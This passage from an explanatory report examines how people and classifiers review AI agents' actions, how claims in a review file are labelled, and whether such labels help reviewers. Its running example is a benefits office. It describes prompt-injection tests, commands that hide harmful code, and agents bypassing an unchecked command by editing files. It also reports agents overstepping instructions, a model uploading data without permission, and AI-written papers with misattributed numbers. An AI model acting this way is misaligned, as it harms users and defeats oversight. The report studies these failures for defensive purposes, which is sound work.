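Approving these actions was not always a mistake. Yan counts an action as overreach if it goes beyond the assigned task, but someone may be glad that the assistant called the airport to confirm a flight. All 31 people in the standing-rules group who were asked to approve that call did so. Another result is harder to explain this way. Before the simulated day, participants had said what they would want in several example cases. When their rule was "ask" and an action matched an example they had answered with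 "never", they approved it 24 times out of 56.

The approval rate of 66.8% may be somewhat inflated, because people who were firmly against an action could write a "never" rule and would not see the prompt. This cannot explain the whole gap with the group that saw every prompt, which approved 40%. Even if participants would have refused all 46 actions that their rules settled, they would have approved 133 of 245, or 54%.

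It is unclear why people approved more after writing rules. Perhaps they felt they had already done the careful part, but the experiment did not test this, and the three designs differed in several ways at once. Participants reported high control under all three. Yan also recruited extra people for the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended. The late recruits probably did not create the gap with per-action approval, because it was 25.0 points in the original random sample, although that sample had only 16 people in the standing-rules group. The day was simulated, with no real money or messages at stake.

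It makes sense for the benefits office to choose "ask" where a caseworker can get information that the program cannot, for instance by phoning an employer when two records conflict. If she would only look at the same two records again, asking her delays the decision without improving it.

### Approving one action after another

Per-action approval blocked the most overreach in Yan's experiment, but each person made only 18 decisions. Someone who works with a programming agent may make dozens or hundreds a day. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to take a single action. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have switched off permission checks at some point or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

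In Anthropic's test with planted commands, the 1,053 testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier in auto mode blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The decline fits the idea that people tire of prompts. Another explanation is that testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so those who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start. To separate the two explanations, Anthropic would have needed to choose at random when each tester saw the dangerous command, and it does not report whether it did.

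Anthropic's counts suggest that having a person check whatever the classifier lets through may add little. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught 6 of those 116, about 5%. This estimate is pessimistic for a real second reviewer, because the testers saw each dangerous command among many ordinary ones. But it suggests that people tended to catch the commands that were also easy for the classifier, so a second reviewer would need better evidence than the text of the command.

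The 89% calls for as much caution as the testers' figure, because it comes from the same artificial test by the company that sells the product. Anthropic doesn't report how often the classifier wrongly blocked commands in this test, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

A second comparison used sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in each session. The model found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

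Users chose their own mode, so one group may have had more cautious users or safer projects. The flagging could also distort the result. For example, if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the harmful share would fall even if auto mode had prevented nothing. The numbers are consistent with auto mode being safer, but they are weaker evidence than the results from the planted commands.

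### Letting a classifier review the actions

Auto mode lets the agent read files, and edit files inside the project, without review, because the user can inspect and undo those edits later. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have hidden instructions.

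The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, it reviews it again with longer reasoning. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees, this second step cut wrongful blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. In the signal detection terms introduced earlier, *d′* rises from about 2.9 to 3.6 and *c* from about −0.1 to 0.8. The full process is better at telling dangerous actions from safe ones, but it needs more evidence before it blocks. This calculation is rough because the two rates come from different sets of actions, and with only 52 cases the full process's true miss rate could easily be between 9% and 30%.

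In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A careful caseworker could make the same mistake with a vague grant of authority. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and it gave similar advice when it made the mode the default.

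Outside tests have found much higher miss rates on harder material. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests that made the aim clear but deliberately left the scope or risk open. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of those that exceeded the user's authority. More than a third of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which the classifier did not check. When the usual command was unavailable, the agent often achieved the same effect by editing a file. Among the 160 actions the classifier checked, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

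Ji and colleagues do not think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because the requests they tested were unusually ambiguous. They ran the test in April 2026, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. The unreviewed edits are still a useful warning for anyone writing a grant of authority. If the benefits office requires review for every suspension but lets the program correct income records without review, the program could stop a payment by changing the income figure.

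Approval can also fail when a harmless-looking command runs harmful code. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command that clears out old files and rebuilds a program. It deletes only temporary files in one project, but deletes the source code in another where someone has written the cleaning instructions differently. An approver who sees only the command cannot tell which it will do.

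Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an ordinary tool secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. They paired each task with a version that had the same request and command but a harmless tool. With auto mode on, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Wu and colleagues used other models in place of Anthropic's agent and classifier, so this result applies to the design of auto mode rather than the product Anthropic sells.

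Wu and colleagues' own system, Caper, runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace and gives another language model a short report of what changed. That model approves the result or has the system undo it. With Caper, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm and 1.0% of the safe twins were blocked. Without the report, the same model was worse at telling dangerous commands from safe ones. It allowed harm in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When Wu and colleagues had the model predict a command's effects from the code, harm fell to 3.9% of the dangerous tasks, but the model still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins.

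Caper's isolated copy cannot undo a sent email or a leaked password, so the system cuts off network access during the trial run. A tool could also behave well in the trial and cause harm later, and neither benchmark included an attacker who tried this. Wu and colleagues tested language models as approvers, and people might use such a report less effectively. Still, the benefits office could easily try the idea by running each day's suspensions on a copy of the payment database and giving the caseworker a list of who would lose money.

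Anthropic also commissioned outside tests against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Trajectory Labs tried to hijack agents by hiding instructions in material the agents read. It made 720 attempts against each of three recent Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This result is weak evidence of how well the classifier works, because the models themselves resisted nearly every attack. Even with the permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models.

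In a weblog post about Anthropic's announcement, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but wants more independent confirmation. He points out that the classifier would still have let through 11% of the planted commands. He also doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which a package's instructions tell the agent to fetch files with a second package before running the tests, and the second package steals the user's data. He would prefer to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. In the benefits office, this would mean giving the program no access to bank details instead of relying on someone to refuse each misuse.

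### Do people review plans more carefully?

Users rejected 39% of plans and 3% of single requests. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people look at plans more closely, which would be useful because one plan could replace dozens of prompts. But users who rejected 39% of plans at random would produce the same figure, so it doesn't show that they reject faulty plans more often than sound ones.

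*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) provides a better test. In the study, 248 people worked with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. The agent wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out step by step. Some participants could edit the plans, some could correct the steps, some could do both, and some could only watch. Three of the plans were sound and three had faults. After seeing each plan, participants said whether they trusted it to produce a correct result.

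Among the people who could not edit the plans, about 13% distrusted the faulty plans and about 13% distrusted the sound ones, averaged over the tasks and groups. On these figures, distrust did not distinguish faulty plans from sound ones.

The averages include a faulty plan that it was not unreasonable to trust. He and colleagues rated plans against an expert's standard, and one they rated as faulty still led to the right result 78% of the time when the agent worked alone. Trust was more clearly misplaced in a currency exchange task. The user wanted two transactions, and the plan put both into one step, although an introductory tutorial had explained that the agent could perform only one action per step. Without editing, the task failed every time, yet 80% to 89% of participants in the two groups trusted the plan.

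Of the 121 people who could edit the plans, 104 changed at least one, but average plan quality fell slightly, from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7 on a five-point scale. They improved the currency plan somewhat, and the task then succeeded in 10% to 13% of cases, but they made all three sound plans worse. For a task that involved setting an alarm, the success rate was 89% to 95% with the original plan and 75% to 82% when participants could edit it. Participants intervened often but were not good at finding what was wrong, which is one way a high rejection rate can arise.

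The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far weaker than current ones, and the participants were online workers doing tasks that were not their own. A programmer reading a plan for her own code knows what she wants and may well spot faults that these workers would miss. To measure how much of the 39% is fault detection, researchers would have to plant faults in the plans, as Anthropic did with single commands.

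Some faults arise only after the plan is approved. For a trip to Japan, the plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. It succeeded 6% of the time when it worked alone and 23% when participants could correct its steps. Both results are poor, but a reviewer who saw only the plan could not have prevented this error. More involvement also took more effort, and participants who edited plans reported more mental demand and frustration.

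Plan approval is still useful for catching faults that are visible only across several steps, such as the program that writes to an outdated address and then suspends the payment because nobody replied. The reviewer has to see those steps together, and someone still needs to check what happens afterwards.

### How many cases to send to a person

Asking more often gives people more chances to catch a fault but less time for each review. Suppose the benefits office has 200 flagged cases a day and one caseworker with seven hours to review them. If every case goes to her, she has about two minutes for each. If firm rules allow or refuse the suspension in 170 cases, she has 14 minutes for each of the other 30.

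Whether a prompt is worth its cost can be written as a simple condition. Let *p* be the share of proposed suspensions that are faulty, *C* the catch rate and *F* the false rejection rate, as before. Let *L* be the harm from a wrongful suspension, *D* the cost of wrongly refusing a sound one, and *k* the cost of the reviewer's time. Compared with letting the program act, asking a person pays off if

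*p* × *C* × *L* > *k* + (1 − *p*) × *F* × *D*

Suppose 5% of suspensions are faulty and each faulty one does $600 of harm. The caseworker's time costs $30 an hour, and she wrongly rejects 5% of sound suspensions, which costs the office $100 each time. If two-minute reviews catch 13.6% of faults, as Anthropic's testers did, each review prevents about $4 of harm on average and costs nearly $6 in her time and wrong rejections. If 14-minute reviews catch half of the faults, each one prevents $15 of harm and costs just under $12.

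The 50% catch rate is an assumption, and the office would have to measure its own rate by planting known errors in the cases. A hurried review that costs more than the losses it prevents does not justify letting the program act without review, because the office can instead leave the program's authority where it was or refuse suspensions in the categories where mistakes are most common. The condition shows why the 30 cases should not be a random sample. A caseworker's 14 minutes are worth more on a case with conflicting records, where *p* is higher, or on a family with no savings, where *L* is higher, than on a claimant who has already confirmed a new job.

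## Marking each statement as sourced, interpretive or unresolved

The benefits office needs to know how often the program is wrong, and about which claimants, before it can decide which suspensions the program may make alone. The director will look for the answer in the review file. An analyst, the vendor and perhaps a language model each wrote parts of that file, and the sentence "the program is accurate" reads the same whether it is based on a trial of 1,000 cases or on a sales brochure. Marking every statement as sourced, interpretive or unresolved makes the difference visible, as long as the marks are correct.

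### Splitting the file into statements

Suppose the analyst's draft contains this sentence: "In our trial of 1,000 cases, the program was as accurate as caseworkers and had no problems with irregular earners." It makes three claims, and one footnote to the trial report would appear to support all of them. A simple procedure for taking such sentences apart has five steps:

1. Split the text into statements that a reader can check one at a time.
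2. Link each statement to the passage that supports it, by page or section.
3. Give each statement one of the three statuses.
4. For an interpretive statement, write down the reasoning and the name of whoever did it. For an unresolved statement, write down what evidence is missing.
5. Name the person who must resolve each open statement, and set a date.

A statement should not be split so far that it loses a detail without which it would mislead. For example, if every case in the trial came from March, a statement about the trial's results should mention March, because a reader who sees the result alone will assume that it also holds in the summer, when seasonal workers change jobs.

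To choose between sourced and interpretive, the analyst can ask whether a reader who has only the linked passage would accept the statement without adding an assumption. Under this test, however, the analyst could copy "the program is as accurate as an experienced caseworker" from the vendor's manual, cite page 3 and call it sourced. The office can prevent this by attributing the claim to the vendor. "The vendor claims in its manual that the program is as accurate as an experienced caseworker" is a sourced statement. The accuracy claim itself is still the vendor's inference, and the file needs the vendor's reasoning for it.

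Unresolved statements come in three kinds, which call for different work:

- **Not sought:** nobody has looked yet, and a phone call may settle the matter.
- **Sought but not found:** someone looked without success. The file should record where, so that the next person doesn't repeat the search. The office may need to collect new data or decide without it.
- **Conflicting:** the sources disagree, and someone has to find out why. Choosing the more convenient source or averaging the two would hide the problem.

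If an office doesn't separate these, "we found no wrongful suspensions" can mean either that someone checked thoroughly or that nobody checked at all.

### Separating information from judgement

US intelligence agencies have had written rules on this since 2007. The National Intelligence University describes their October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as flawed, and as one of several that used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004, after that estimate and the 9/11 attacks, Congress passed a law that requires evaluations of whether intelligence products express uncertainty properly. Intelligence Community Directive 203 turned that requirement into standards for analysts.

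The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, replaced the 2007 directive with *Analytic Standards* (2015). It requires analysts to distinguish underlying information from assumptions and judgements. An assumption is a supposition that frames or supports an argument, and a judgement is a conclusion drawn from information, analysis and assumptions. When an assumption is central to an argument or fills an important gap in the information, analysts should state it explicitly and explain what follows if it is wrong. Where appropriate, they should also name signs that would change the judgement.

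An entry in the benefits office's file could follow the same pattern: "We assume that a job loss reaches the payroll registry within a month. If it takes longer, the program will suspend benefits for people who have no income. A rise in complaints from people who have just lost a job would suggest that the assumption is wrong."

The directive also defines words for likelihood as ranges of probability. "Likely" means 55 to 80%, "unlikely" means 20 to 45%, and "very unlikely" means 5 to 20%. An analyst who called a wrongful suspension "unlikely" would therefore be reporting a 20 to 45% chance of one, which is worryingly high. Analysts may not combine a likelihood with a confidence level in one sentence, because a reader could confuse the probability of an event with the strength of the basis for the estimate.

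A companion rule, Directive 206, covers citations. The Federation of American Scientists dates the current version to 22 January 2015. Under ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, analysts must cite a source whenever they refer to it directly or a specific part of their analysis depends on it. They should cite the most original source that presents the information in a usable form, so a benefits analyst who found a trial result on the vendor's slides would cite the trial report. They must also describe a source's quality, such as its age, completeness or possible bias, where it matters to a judgement. If the information in a document is much older than the document itself, they must point that out, as with a 2026 trial report that uses payroll records from 2023.

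Three more of ODNI's provisions would suit a review file. ODNI encourages a short summary of all the sources, including which ones conflict. Analysts may not add background references merely to show how much they read. If a source can change or disappear, such as a web page or a phone call, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. In December 2024 ODNI added standards for citing public and commercial data, including AI-powered services, as Federal News Network reported. Agencies remove the sourcing information before they release a product to the public, which would suit the benefits office badly because a claimant's lawyer may be the reader most likely to notice a bad citation.

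Rules like these help only if different people apply them in the same way. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman list this among the assumptions behind Directive 203 in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*. The directive also rests on the assumptions that its standards capture good reasoning and that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgements. Two controlled experiments by Marcoci and colleagues found operational problems, so an office should probably have two people label the same few pages before it trusts either with the whole file.

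In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to cite the source sentences that support each sentence of its answer, with one of three labels. "Quotation" means the answer copies or closely paraphrases the source, "compression" that it condenses a longer passage or several passages, and "inference" that it draws a conclusion the sources support but do not state.

In the benefits office's file, quotations and compressions would count as sourced and inferences as interpretive. Compressions need more care than quotations. If large employers report to the registry every month and small ones every quarter, the compression "the registry receives monthly reports" is wrong for everyone who works for a small employer. GenProve has no label for an unresolved statement. The annotators who prepared Wei and colleagues' data discarded answers such as "I do not know". That is reasonable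 when building a dataset of answers, but a model trained on it would have few examples of leaving a question open.

### Recording the doubts that would defeat a claim

Labels alone do not show which statements would defeat the proposal if they were false. Engineers address this with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument breaks one main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each.

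Engineers call a doubt that would break the argument a defeater. In *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University distinguish three kinds. For the claim that the program is as accurate as caseworkers, they might look like this:

| Kind of doubt | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Rebutting** | The claim itself | A recheck shows that caseworkers were right in most cases where they and the program disagreed. |
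| **Undermining** | The evidence | The trial used payroll records from 2023. |
| **Undercutting** | The step from evidence to claim | Two parties can agree and both be wrong. |

Each doubt should stay in the file next to its answer. If the office switches to a new registry, a reviewer can then see which answers no longer hold.

Labelling a hazard as unresolved protects people only if a named person has to act on the label before the system goes into use. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had been a box-ticking exercise, because the people who wrote it assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. They left roughly 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified".

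AI developers have begun to borrow the method. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers of the most capable systems should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. On 28 September 2026, after several incidents in which its agents had acted without permission, OpenAI proposed that developers produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. The proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, since each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

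OpenAI's proposal covers training, not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It recommends storing records of agents' actions in a form that nobody can edit. Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The leaders responsible for the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

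OpenAI also wants developers to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading other models, so that they can undo the effects. A review file needs the same kind of tracing so that, if the trial report turns out to contain a mistake, the office can find every statement that relied on it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company has since introduced safety cases, that it requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, and that its requirements slow the release of models. This is OpenAI's own account of its practice, and a veto means little until someone has used it against a run the company wanted.

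### An invented file for the benefits office

The file below, including all its numbers and documents, is invented. In the trial it describes, the program and a caseworker each decided whether to suspend payments in the same 1,000 cases.

| No. | Statement | Status | Basis, or what is missing | Who must resolve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | The system and caseworkers agreed in 940 of 1,000 cases. | Sourced | Trial report, p. 4 | – |
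| **2** | Caseworkers saw the system's answer before they gave their own. | Sourced | Trial plan, section 2 | – |
| **3** | The system is as accurate as caseworkers. | Interpretive | Analyst's inference from 1; assumes that each side was right in about half of the 60 disagreements | Analyst |
| **4** | The system's error rate for irregular earners is unknown. | Unresolved: sought but not found | The trial included only 12 such cases | Head of testing |
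| **5** | The number of current claimants with irregular earnings is unknown. | Unresolved: not sought | Nobody has searched the claims database | Data manager |
| **6** | The time a job loss takes to reach the registry is uncertain. | Unresolved: conflicting | Registry agreement: one month; caseworkers' log: up to ten weeks | Registry liaison officer |
| **7** | The system should suspend payments without a caseworker. | Interpretive | Recommendation; needs 3, a low error rate in 4, and a short delay in 6 | Director |

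Agreement in 94% of cases sounds like strong support for statement 3, but it leaves the comparison fairly open. There are only two possible decisions, so in each of the 60 disagreements exactly one side was right. If the system was right in *x* of them, then

system's accuracy − caseworkers' accuracy = [*x* − (60 − *x*)] / 1,000

The difference can therefore be anything from 6 percentage points in the caseworkers' favour to 6 points in the system's favour. Rechecking the 60 cases against payslips would narrow this range and, at 14 minutes each, would take two working days.

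The recheck cannot remove the doubt raised by statement 2. Caseworkers who saw the system's answer first may have followed it in cases they would have decided differently alone. If they had decided independently, there might have been 100 disagreements, and the difference in accuracy could have been as much as 10 points either way. The 940 agreements also don't show how accurate the caseworkers or the system are, because a caseworker and a program that rely on the same outdated payroll record will make the same mistake.

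The trial included only 12 irregular earners, too few for a reliable estimate of the system's error rate in that group. Even if the system had decided all 12 cases correctly, a true error rate of up to 22% would be compatible with that result at the usual 95% level. The statement "The system made no errors among 12 irregular earners" would then be correct and sourced, but many readers would take it as good news, so the file should put the 22% figure next to it.

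Statement 6 may not be a real conflict. The registry might update its records every month, as agreed, while some employers take weeks to report that someone has left. If so, the liaison officer should replace the entry with two sourced statements, and the program should treat a recent payroll record as less reliable.

### A recommendation is no firmer than its weakest premise

The director might add up the file and notice that most of it looks solid. That would be a mistake, because the recommendation needs all of its premises at once. Suppose it needs three, to which the analyst gives probabilities of 99%, 90% and 60%. All three cannot be true more often than the least likely one is, so

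P(A and B and C) ≤ the smallest of P(A), P(B) and P(C)

which is 60% here. If the premises are independent of each other, the figure is 53%. Another source for the first premise would barely change it, whereas better evidence for the third could change it a lot.

This limit applies only to premises that the recommendation needs. If either of two separate trials would be enough to support it, one can fail and the recommendation still stands. The recommendation could also be right for reasons that nobody wrote down, but the director has to decide based on the support in the file, and the weakest premise limits that support.

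In the invented file, the recommendation depends on the error rate being low for irregular earners. That is unresolved, so the 940 agreements cannot justify full authority. The office could wait for a larger trial, or it could narrow the recommendation and let the program suspend payments only for people with regular earnings. The narrower recommendation would not depend on statement 4.

But the narrower version needs a new premise, that the program can tell who has irregular earnings. If it infers this from registry records that may be ten weeks old, it depends on the conflict in statement 6, and someone who lost a steady job last month will look like a regular earner. The analyst should add the new premise to the file and label it before anyone calls the narrower grant safe.

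The director may also accept an open question and go ahead, perhaps because the 14 days' notice gives claimants time to object. She should then record the answer she is relying on as an assumption and write down what will happen if it is false, as intelligence analysts are asked to do under Directive 203. Labelling a file of 400 statements at three minutes each takes 20 hours, so a small office might save work by tracing back from the recommendation and starting with the dozen statements it depends on.

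### How labels go wrong

An accurate citation can point to a false or outdated source. Directive 206's notes on a source's age and quality help catch this, as does asking the people who use the source. When a language model prepares the file, someone should also check where its sources came from. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reports that in one of the six incidents OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, a model uploaded research data to the internet without permission so that it could cite the data.

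It is harder to notice when a real source does not support the claim. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied papers that AI agents wrote about their own experiments. Nine agents each attempted 15 research problems in a public benchmark, and only 21 of the 135 submissions passed its integrity check. The researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run.

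A reviewer who only searches the files for the number will miss most such errors. In this sample, such a search accepted 87 to 95% of the misattributed numbers. One agent reported a result of 0.1000, a value that appears 24 times in its files, and the best match was a configuration setting. In the benefits office, the figure 940 might be on page 4 of the trial report but describe an earlier version of the program.

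Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that compares the words around a number in the paper with the words around it in the result files. The checker repeats the comparison with up to ten slightly altered numbers, and certifies the original only if it matches well enough and better than every altered number. Human annotators could trace 78 of the 85 numbers it certified (92%, with a 95% confidence interval of 84 to 97%).

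The checker certified only about a quarter of the numbers. Annotators could still trace 57% of the rest in one sample and 72% in another. An office using such a tool should therefore mark uncertified numbers as unresolved rather than false, and have a person look at them. The language model Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the annotators, recognised more of the traceable numbers than the checker did but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

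A language model may also cite a correct source that had little influence on its answer. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, had a small model answer 7,405 questions with citations. Its citations scored 71.55% on average against the correct sources, but only 53.53% of its answers were right, partly because the scoring was strict about wording. For one question, they removed the sources one at a time and had the model answer again. Removing one of the cited sources made little difference, while removing any one of seven uncited sources changed the output.

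One example from a small model cannot show how common this problem is in current systems. The problem matters little for a sourced statement, because the reviewer can check the statement against the passage regardless of how the model produced it. Interpretive statements need more caution, because the reasoning a model writes down may not be what led it to the conclusion. The reviewer should check whether the written reasoning supports the conclusion on its own.

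An inference can also pass as a fact. GenProve's results suggest that language models often fail to mark inferences properly. Three annotators rated 200 answers from each model on a scale from 0 to 5, with separate scores for each type of label:

| Model | Quotation | Compression | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GenProve** | 4.16 | 2.57 | 1.94 |
| **GPT-5** | 3.22 | 2.33 | 0.63 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 3.95 | 1.28 | 0.16 |

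Annotators had to give a model 0 for inference if the reference answer contained an inference and the model labelled none. Gemini's 0.16 may therefore mean that it rarely used the label, not that it reasoned badly. In a review file, though, a missing inference label is the error that matters. Another language model suggested the reference labels, and experts then checked them. Wei and colleagues concede that some bias may remain, particularly for inferences. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, and newer models may well do better.

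The annotators rated the text of all three models between 4.2 and 4.4, so the quality of the prose did not indicate the quality of the labels. Citing the right document did not reliably indicate a correct label either. On a combined measure of correctness and completeness, GenProve scored 92% for citing the right documents, but 51% when it had to identify the exact sentence and the type of support. An office that checks only whether each footnote leads to a relevant document would miss many errors in the sentence cited or the type of support.

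The most dangerous error may be an omitted doubt. Even if every statement in the Robodebt proposal had been correctly cited, ministers would still not have read that lawyers had questioned the scheme. Wei and colleagues warn that a model can cite its sources correctly while omitting counter-evidence in the same documents. To find an omission, someone has to look outside the file. One method is to ask a caseworker who has not read the file to list the ten things she would want to know before trusting the program, then check the file for each one. If she asks about people who have just lost a job and the file has no entry on them, the analyst should add one, even if it can only be "unresolved: not sought".

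### Checking a sample of labels

The office can estimate how reliable the 400 labels are by rechecking a random sample of 60. It gives those statements, without their labels, to someone who did not write the file. She opens each linked passage and assigns a status herself, and the office then counts how many of the original labels were wrong. Alfaqeeh and colleagues took a similar precaution by not showing their annotators the checker's verdicts.

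If a share *q* of all labels is wrong, the chance that 60 random ones contain no error is (1 − *q*)⁶⁰. This falls to 5% when *q* is 4.9%. So if the office checks 60 labels and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all labels are wrong. A file of 400 statements could still contain nearly 20 wrong labels. One error among the 60 would raise the upper bound to 7.7%. To get an upper bound of 1%, the office would need to check 299 labels and find no errors.

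The calculation assumes that the second person notices every wrong label. If she notices only four in five, the bound rises from 4.9% to 6.1%. A combined sample can also miss a high error rate in one category. If 50 of the 60 statements are sourced and 10 are interpretive, up to 26% of the interpretive labels could be wrong even if the check finds no errors. Because models did so much worse with inferences than with quotations, an office that uses a model to draft its file should sample the two separately.

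Checking a random sample of labels cannot reveal a doubt that nobody wrote down, because it has no label. The sample is also as likely to include a harmless error, such as a wrong date in the registry's history, as a guess marked as sourced that could justify the whole grant of authority. If a file of 400 statements contains one such guess, a random sample of 60 has only a 15% chance of including it. The office should therefore check every statement that the recommendation depends on and use random sampling for the rest.

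## Whether visible sources and doubts help reviewers find errors

Suppose the benefits office has checked the status label on every statement in the director's file, and all the labels are correct. She might find faults in the program that she would have missed without the labels, or she might still miss them and sign more confidently.

Experiments on displays of this kind measure four outcomes: trust (how reliable a person believes the system to be), confidence (how sure she is of her own decision), time (how long she takes to decide), and errors caught, measured by the catch rate. Any of these can change without the others. A director who trusts the program less may still approve it, and one who decides in half the time may still miss the same fault. Of the four, only errors caught directly affects whether a claimant wrongly loses a payment.

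### Sources and explanations pull in different directions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI assistant called Theta, and half of the answers were wrong. Some answers stood alone, some had a paragraph of explanation, some had three web links, and some had both. Participants could open the links, but Kim and colleagues asked them not to search the web themselves.

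Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected a wrong answer gave the right one. This lets us convert the results directly into catch rates and false rejection rates. The table also shows sensitivity (*d′*) and the criterion (*c*), calculated from these rates with the earlier formulas. These two values are rough because the rates pool many people.

| Shown with the answer | Catch rate | False rejection rate | *d′* | *c* | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1–7) |
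|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.33 | 0.61 | 4.92 |
| **Explanation** | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 | 5.47 |
| **Sources** | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.15 | 0.55 | 5.43 |
| **Both** | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.10 | 0.79 | 5.61 |

Sensitivity is low throughout because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones.

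Sources raised the catch rate by 10 percentage points and lowered the false rejection rate by 6, so people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Explanations lowered both rates. They mainly made people more willing to accept Theta's answers, right or wrong, which appears in the table as a higher *c*. This is a problem for a review file because interpretive statements are supposed to come with their reasoning, and well-written reasoning may persuade the director even if it is unsound.

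People became more confident with every addition, even when Theta was wrong. People who saw links under a wrong answer were about half a point more confident than people who saw the bare answer, although more than two-thirds of them got the question wrong. If the director says the new file makes her feel surer, the office learns almost nothing about how many faults she would catch.

Participants agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself. In the Brazil question, Theta's wrong "yes" came with population figures of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Three of the twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction like this. Participants agreed with 69.7% of those answers, compared with 83.3% when the wrong explanation was consistent. Kim and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random,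 so those three questions may have been easier. Still, the result suggests putting the numbers behind an inference next to it, where a reader can notice if they don't support it.

### A source can be checked or merely noticed

Participants differed widely in how often they used the sources, which the average effect does not show. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but did not open them. People who opened a link also spent about twice as long on the question, 2.11 minutes compared with 1.08.

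People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful anyway. An earlier, smaller study by Kim and colleagues gives some reason to think that the checking itself helped. In it, 16 people thought aloud while they answered questions with ChatGPT. They reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given them a wrong one, and in 7 of those cases they had checked a source. They looked at sources 30 times in all and still agreed with a wrong answer 4 times.

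Sources can influence readers who never open them. Several participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. This did little damage in the experiment because the links were all real and relevant, but poor citations could make a file seem just as credible.

An experiment on data analysis had a similar result. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that analyses visits to an online shop and links each number in its answer to the steps that produced it. For example, a user who points at "31.3%" sees that the chatbot selected mobile visits from South Africa, found that 67.3% put something in the cart and 36% reached the checkout, and subtracted the second figure from the first.

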